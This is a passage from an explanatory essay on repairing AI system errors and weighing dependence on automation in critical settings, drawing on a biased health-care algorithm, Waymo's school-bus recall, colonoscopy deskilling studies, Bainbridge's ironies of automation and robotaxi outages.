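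Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied an algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients who received extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

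Testing whether the program predicted costs accurately would not have revealed this. The researchers needed separate evidence of how ill the patients were, which their unusually detailed data provided. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that companies usually keep such algorithms secret, so independent researchers must study them from the outside and can often only guess why a disparity arises. Mullainathan is therefore comparing a difficult undercover study of employers with a study of an algorithm to which researchers had good access, and the difference in effort would have been smaller without that access.

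The correction went well once the researchers had diagnosed the problem. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new version that predicted a combination of costs and chronic illness. The new version reduced one measure of the bias by 86%, or by 84% according to HealthExec.

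The repair was quick to design because the bias came largely from one choice, using cost to stand for illness, and because the manufacturer cooperated. Putting it into use depended on many separate health systems. Mullainathan says many of them accepted the researchers' free help, but he does not say that all did. According to Omar, in *Unabashed Bias*, the manufacturer also defended the program's accuracy for its original purpose and called on its customers to make sure that underserved patients received effective care.

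Mullainathan made his argument conditional on companies storing the data they use to build and test algorithms, and on a well-funded regulator with trained auditors to examine them. In 2019 he wrote that the United States did not have such regulation. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) describes a more basic objection from critics who think AI should not be used for some high-stakes decisions, however well its makers can repair it.

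### Waymo and the school buses

A company that owns every copy of a system can change them all without waiting for customers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, did this in November 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. US drivers generally have to wait while a bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm.

Waymo's software included a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, gives the dates:

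| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the faulty release widely |
| 22 September | First known incident |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such incidents and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent software change |
| 5–17 November | All 3,067 affected vehicles receive it in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to issue a formal recall |

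Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the last update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault. Its own monitoring found the first incident. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, a media report prompted the regulator's investigation in October, and the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. Outsiders could see this error more easily than a wrongly refused benefit because a car that passes a stopped bus breaks the law in public, sometimes in front of the bus's own cameras.

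Later violations make the case look less like a success. In a letter of 5 November, Waymo assured the district that updates were in place, but its cars were still receiving them until the 17th. Five of the Austin violations came after the letter. Another followed on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka (2025), an official at the regulator, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether the company had done so. Waymo declined the district's request. A pause at those hours would have protected the children while engineers checked the repair, but Waymo would have provided fewer rides.

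At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, according to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This gives some support to Mullainathan, since no software update can correct those five drivers. The incident also shows that repairing the software may not end the harm if a person can reintroduce the same mistake.

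On 9 November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Waymo installed the change across its fleet in under two weeks, but a year later the regulator was still asking whether it had solved the problem.

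Waymo has since recalled its software for other faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove at speed into motorway construction zones, in some cases because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. This weighting error resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software put the rule against blocking a bus ahead of the rule to wait for it. After a repair, engineers should therefore test the situation that caused the complaint and also check for similar conflicts between rules.

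### Repairing past decisions

Correcting the software changes only later decisions. Someone still has to find the people already harmed, reconsider their cases and compensate them for what they lost, which can take much longer than the correction itself.

In the earlier example, the fast office wrongly refuses 2,328 people before it stops the error. By then it has refused about 25,600 people from the disadvantaged group, most of them correctly, and it doesn't know which refusals were wrong. Ten reviewers spending 12 minutes on each file would need about 85 working days to check them all. The corrected system could recheck the files in less than a month at its normal speed and produce a shortlist for the reviewers, but only if the office has kept the information used for each decision.

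Some organisations wait for people to appeal instead of reopening every affected case, although most people never appeal. Reopening every case costs money and may expose the organisation to further claims, but an organisation that already knows its system was wrong has little other reason to make each person prove it again. Even with a court case supporting them, people wronged by Robodebt waited up to five years for refunds.

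Sometimes nobody can work out what a person harmed by an error is owed. Knight's trades moved the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, so some other traders gained while others paid too much or received too little. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and an independent review of Knight's controls, but no compensation for those who lost. A patient the health algorithm passed over might still join a care programme after the repair, but they will still have missed care while they were ill.

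## Deciding how far to depend on AI in a critical setting

When nobody can repair the damage afterwards, an organisation has to ask whether it should depend on an AI system at all. People who call such dependence inherently risky usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. A reliable system leaves people with less practice and less reason to pay attention.
2. When it fails, they have to take over a task they are poorly prepared for.
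3. In a critical setting, they have no time to recover.

If this is right, a system that hardly ever fails may do more damage when it does fail than one that fails every week.

Most of the argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about automatic controls in industrial plants and aircraft, not AI. Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the controls and take over when they fail, and the automation makes both jobs harder.

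Tony Bader, a company executive, gives a similar warning about offices in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). He argues that firms whose staff routinely accept AI recommendations become efficient in familiar conditions but fragile when conditions change. He offers no data to support this.

### Do people lose attention and skill?

Of the first premise's two claims, the loss of attention has better support. Experiments on automation complacency show it, and Bainbridge cited older research in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened.

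Bainbridge also expected operators' skills to fade. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring automatic controls may handle the plant like a beginner. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that practice.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres installed the AI, they used it only on some days.

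| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The doctors had found at least as much before they had the AI as they did with it, but someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that it helped. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI in the same way, because the doctors in the comparison group were using AI on other days.

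The AI may not have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested the extra work could explain the fall. The patients also differed somewhat between the periods, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

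Most of the change came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which would also happen if those starting rates had been unusually high by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question, in an exchange of letters that also includes one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

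Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the effect in a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
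|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided results had changed significantly. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The decline may therefore come from a habit that disappears once doctors stop using AI.

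That would be good news for a hospital that plans to give up its AI, but less so for one whose AI breaks down while people are still used to relying on it, which is closer to the Polish situation. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had about two years to improve anyway, and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

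Other results are also mixed. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Pedersen and colleagues followed a single centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and report that detection without AI did not decline. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues even found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later examinations, but they compared only six people.

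Reliable automation can weaken people's skills, but it doesn't always. The effect probably depends on how much practice they still get and whether they use the AI to check their own work or rely on it to direct their attention.

### Are the people who take over badly prepared?

In 2014 Onnasch and three co-authors combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. For each, they calculated a rank correlation, where +1 means performance improved with every step up in automation, −1 means it got worse with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

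| Average correlation with more automation | All experiments with data | Those in which automation began to choose the action |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More automation tended to help during routine operation and hurt when people suddenly had to do the work themselves. The damage seemed greatest once the machine selected what to do as well as presenting or interpreting information. A program that picks a patient's treatment would therefore be riskier than one that shows a doctor where a scan looks abnormal.

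The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments in that column appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Overall, nine experiments measured it, and three of those found no clear effect. The participants were mostly students, and no experiment trained them by letting them experience a failure first.

In a later exchange about this research, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce from a laboratory task.

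On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French accident investigators' final report of 2012, ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched itself off because the readings no longer agreed, and the co-pilots had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost their lift, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

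The false readings lasted about a minute at most, and the aircraft could have flown on if the crew had kept it roughly level. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. This closely fits Bainbridge's argument that someone who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. But better manual skills might not have been enough, since the investigators also blamed poor cooperation in the cockpit and confusing signals, including a stall warning that stopped when the measured speed became very low.

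The crash doesn't show that airliners would be safer without autopilots. Nobody investigates the flights on which an autopilot prevented a tired pilot's mistake.

### Is there time to recover?

The third premise depends on the task more than on the technology, and Bainbridge herself did not claim that it always holds. Her advice differs according to how quickly a failure does harm:

- If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down.
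- If the process can run on safely for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong.
- If a failure does its damage within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. Where nobody can build a reliable one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, the process should not exist.

Some tasks fall in between. A pilot can't stop an aircraft in the air, but can rehearse a few responses thoroughly enough to gain time to think. If a clinic's AI fails, the clinic can usually carry on without it or postpone the examination, so it may depend on AI for important work without every failure becoming an emergency.

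Stopping can be a safe response for one machine but harmful when a hundred machines do it at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The outage affected at least 100 cars, according to Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure*. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and had to send officers to the scene along with company staff (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries. Wang (2026), in the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, reports that passengers waited for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles had hit some of the cars.

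A single stalled taxi needs one tow truck, but a hundred taxis stalled by the same fault block the roads that the tow trucks need.

A shared cause can overwhelm the human backup in the same way. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected up to 130,000 customers, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped mid-journey (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

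Suppose a company has ten remote assistants who need 30 seconds per question, so they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal evening its cars send five questions a minute, and nobody waits. If a power cut raises that to 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes it holds 300 questions, and a car that sends one then will wait 15 minutes for an answer. The company has four times the staff it normally needs, but it planned for cars getting into difficulty one at a time.

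### How the human alternative performs

An organisation that decides against AI still needs people to do the work, and people also make systematic errors. In 2018 Kleinberg and others studied several hundred thousand cases in which New York City judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. They trained a program to predict which defendants would miss their court dates, the risk judges are supposed to consider under state law. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

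Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have turned up, so the researchers used the fact that some judges are stricter than others although they receive similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the program choose which of them to jail as well, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. They estimated that the program could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures to appear, while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic defendants among those in jail.

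In these simulations, the program's ranking decides who goes to jail, but real judges can depart from a risk score, as they did in Kentucky. Judges may also know something the data omit, such as how a defendant behaved in court, or care about things the program did not predict, such as whether the defendant has children at home. The comparison also treats jail as the only way to prevent missed court dates, although courts can reduce them by sending reminders. The study is good evidence that judges misjudge risk, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a court relied on the program.

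For driverless cars there are records of real use. In 2024 researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with what the insurer would expect from human drivers over the same distance:

| Claims | Waymo | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | 9 | 78 |
| Injury | 2 | 26 |

The figures for human drivers came from the insurer's own records, which makes the comparison more credible than a company's account of itself, but Waymo staff were among the authors. Fully independent evidence is harder to produce. Companies have to report crashes to the US regulator, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven, which comes from the companies.

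Deaths are too rare to compare over 25.3 million miles. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary driving over that distance would involve about 0.3 deaths. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than that of ordinary driving. The record may also not hold in new places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to 15 US cities.

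Claims per mile are also almost useless for judging an evening like the one in Wuhan, because cars stopped in the road cause few insurance claims, however badly they obstruct an ambulance.

People can also do harm by acting slowly. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, kills more patients the longer treatment is delayed. In 2022 Adams and others reported on an AI system that monitored patients' records at five US hospitals and alerted staff to possible sepsis. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone ordered antibiotics. When a doctor or nurse confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjustment for differences between patients. If the quick response caused the whole difference, it saved about one in 30 of the patients who received it.

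The hospitals did not randomly assign which patients' alerts got a quick response, so part of the difference may have another cause. For example, wards with more staff may respond faster and also give better care. One of the lead researchers had founded a company to sell the system. Still, the study describes a kind of dependence that people arguing about automation tend to overlook, in which clinicians make every decision but the AI helps them make it sooner.

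### Does "inherently" survive?

If people rely on a system to do their work, they will do it worse, later or not at all when the system stops. Dependence always adds this risk, whether on AI, electricity or a hospital's only heart surgeon. But the total risk doesn't necessarily go up, because the system may prevent more harm on ordinary days than its failures cause.

Suppose staff who process a service's cases by hand make mistakes that harm 100 people a year, a few every week. An AI system would harm 40 people in a normal year, but each year it would also have a 2% chance of a general failure that harms another 1,000. The system would harm an average of 40 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 60 people a year, well below 100, but a year with a general failure would harm about ten times as many people as a normal year with staff.

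The service could keep its staff in practice by having them handle 10% of cases without the system. This would harm six more people a year, because staff make more mistakes than the system. Suppose this practice would let them take over well enough in a general failure to protect 800 of the 1,000.

| Arrangement | Harmed in an ordinary year | Extra harmed in a general failure | Average per year |
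|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100 | none | 100 |
| System without a fallback | 40 | 1,000 | 60 |
| System with practised staff | 46 | 200 | 50 |

Here the practice causes six deaths a year but prevents an average of 16, because a general failure has a 2% chance of happening each year and practice would prevent 800 deaths if it did. If that chance were below 0.75%, practice would increase the average number of deaths, and the service would have to decide how many extra deaths a year it would accept to make the worst case less severe.

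The averages give the same weight to a person harmed in a general failure as to one harmed on an ordinary day. That may be about right for late benefit payments, as long as the office can pay everyone within days and cover their bank charges. In that case, the system is the better choice even without a fallback. Equal weighting is wrong for ambulance calls. A thousand people who need help at once do worse than a thousand spread over ten years, because the hospitals fill up and nobody can lend a crew.

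If harm in a general failure counts three times as much per person, the system without a fallback averages 40 + 0.02 × 3,000 = 100, which is no better than people alone. With practised staff as the fallback, the harm would have to count 13.5 times as much to cancel the system's advantage. So where harm is hard to reverse, the decision depends mostly on the fallback.

It also depends on the 2% yearly chance of a general failure, which is the number an assessor is least likely to know. Without a fallback, and with every person counted equally, the system stops being better than people if that chance reaches 6%. Even at 6%, a service would more likely than not go ten years without a general failure, so a clean record of that length can't show that the system is the safer choice.

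Dependence on AI inherently adds some risk, but it is unproven that it raises the total risk. The case that it does is strongest for tasks where a failure affects everyone at once, nobody can undo the harm, and people have stopped doing the work themselves. An organisation can't always change the first two conditions, but it can influence whether people keep doing the work.

### Making the decision

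Before the system is introduced, the assessor should first measure how well people do the work without it. In the Polish study, the doctors' unaided results may no longer have been a fair standard once the AI was in use. The baseline should include how long people take, what harm the delay causes, and which groups they treat worse. The system will usually look worse than an imaginary careful official, and it may look too good beside staff who have already stopped practising.

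The assessor should next list the failures that would strike everywhere at once, such as the loss of power, the network or a cloud provider, a faulty update like the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall, or a supplier withdrawing or changing its model. For each, the assessor should ask whether the backup would fail too. Staff can't take over if the case files are on the failed servers, and remote assistants are little use if everybody needs them in the same ten minutes. Bainbridge adds that automatic controls can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so she wanted systems to fail obviously.

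The organisation should then rehearse working without the system. Suppose the benefits office with ten reviewers loses the system that makes its 3,000 decisions a day. The reviewers can decide 300 a day by hand, so a three-day outage leaves 8,100 cases undecided. That may be tolerable if no more than 300 a day are urgent and someone can pick them out without the software. A rehearsal shows whether anyone can, and how long people need to understand the state of the work before they take over. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency does not have that time.

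Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat taking over from a failing system and spotting its errors as separate forms of oversight. Taking over requires people who know enough about the current situation to step in safely. They also stress that somebody has to assign and train these people, and they warn against making people responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm.

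Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is not possible. Some operators may welcome this. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Because unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, she wanted training to teach general problem-solving as well as responses to particular failures.

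Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and audit results with and without it separately. Doctors who work on real patients without the AI may miss adenomas that they would have found with it. A 2025 analysis of 28 randomised trials, cited in the review *Colorectal Cancer*, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by a relative 20%. From a baseline of 28.4%, that is nearly six patients in every 100 whose adenomas a doctor would find only with the AI on. The harm could be smaller if the trials overstated the benefit, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the extra detection reduces cancer or deaths. Where a good simulator exists, doctors can practise without putting patients at this risk.

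An audit also needs enough cases. A clinic needs about 820 unaided examinations before the AI arrives and as many afterwards to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to the formula for comparing two rates. A doctor who does 100 unaided examinations a year would take about eight years to reach 820, so clinics will have to pool their results.

Finally, the organisation should write down before the launch what would make it withdraw the system and who can order the withdrawal. It might withdraw the system if unaided results fall a set amount below the baseline, if staff fail a rehearsal, or if an audit finds a systematic error that the supplier can't correct within a week. The withdrawal could be partial, with the office still using the system to sort files while people go back to deciding what to do with them. The experiments on breakdowns also support this division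 of work.

These conditions are hard to enforce without a working fallback. The office can switch off a biased system on the day it confirms the error, provided staff can take over the urgent cases and the rest can wait. But if nobody remembers how to decide a case by hand, managers may keep the system running for months while they train staff or look for another supplier.
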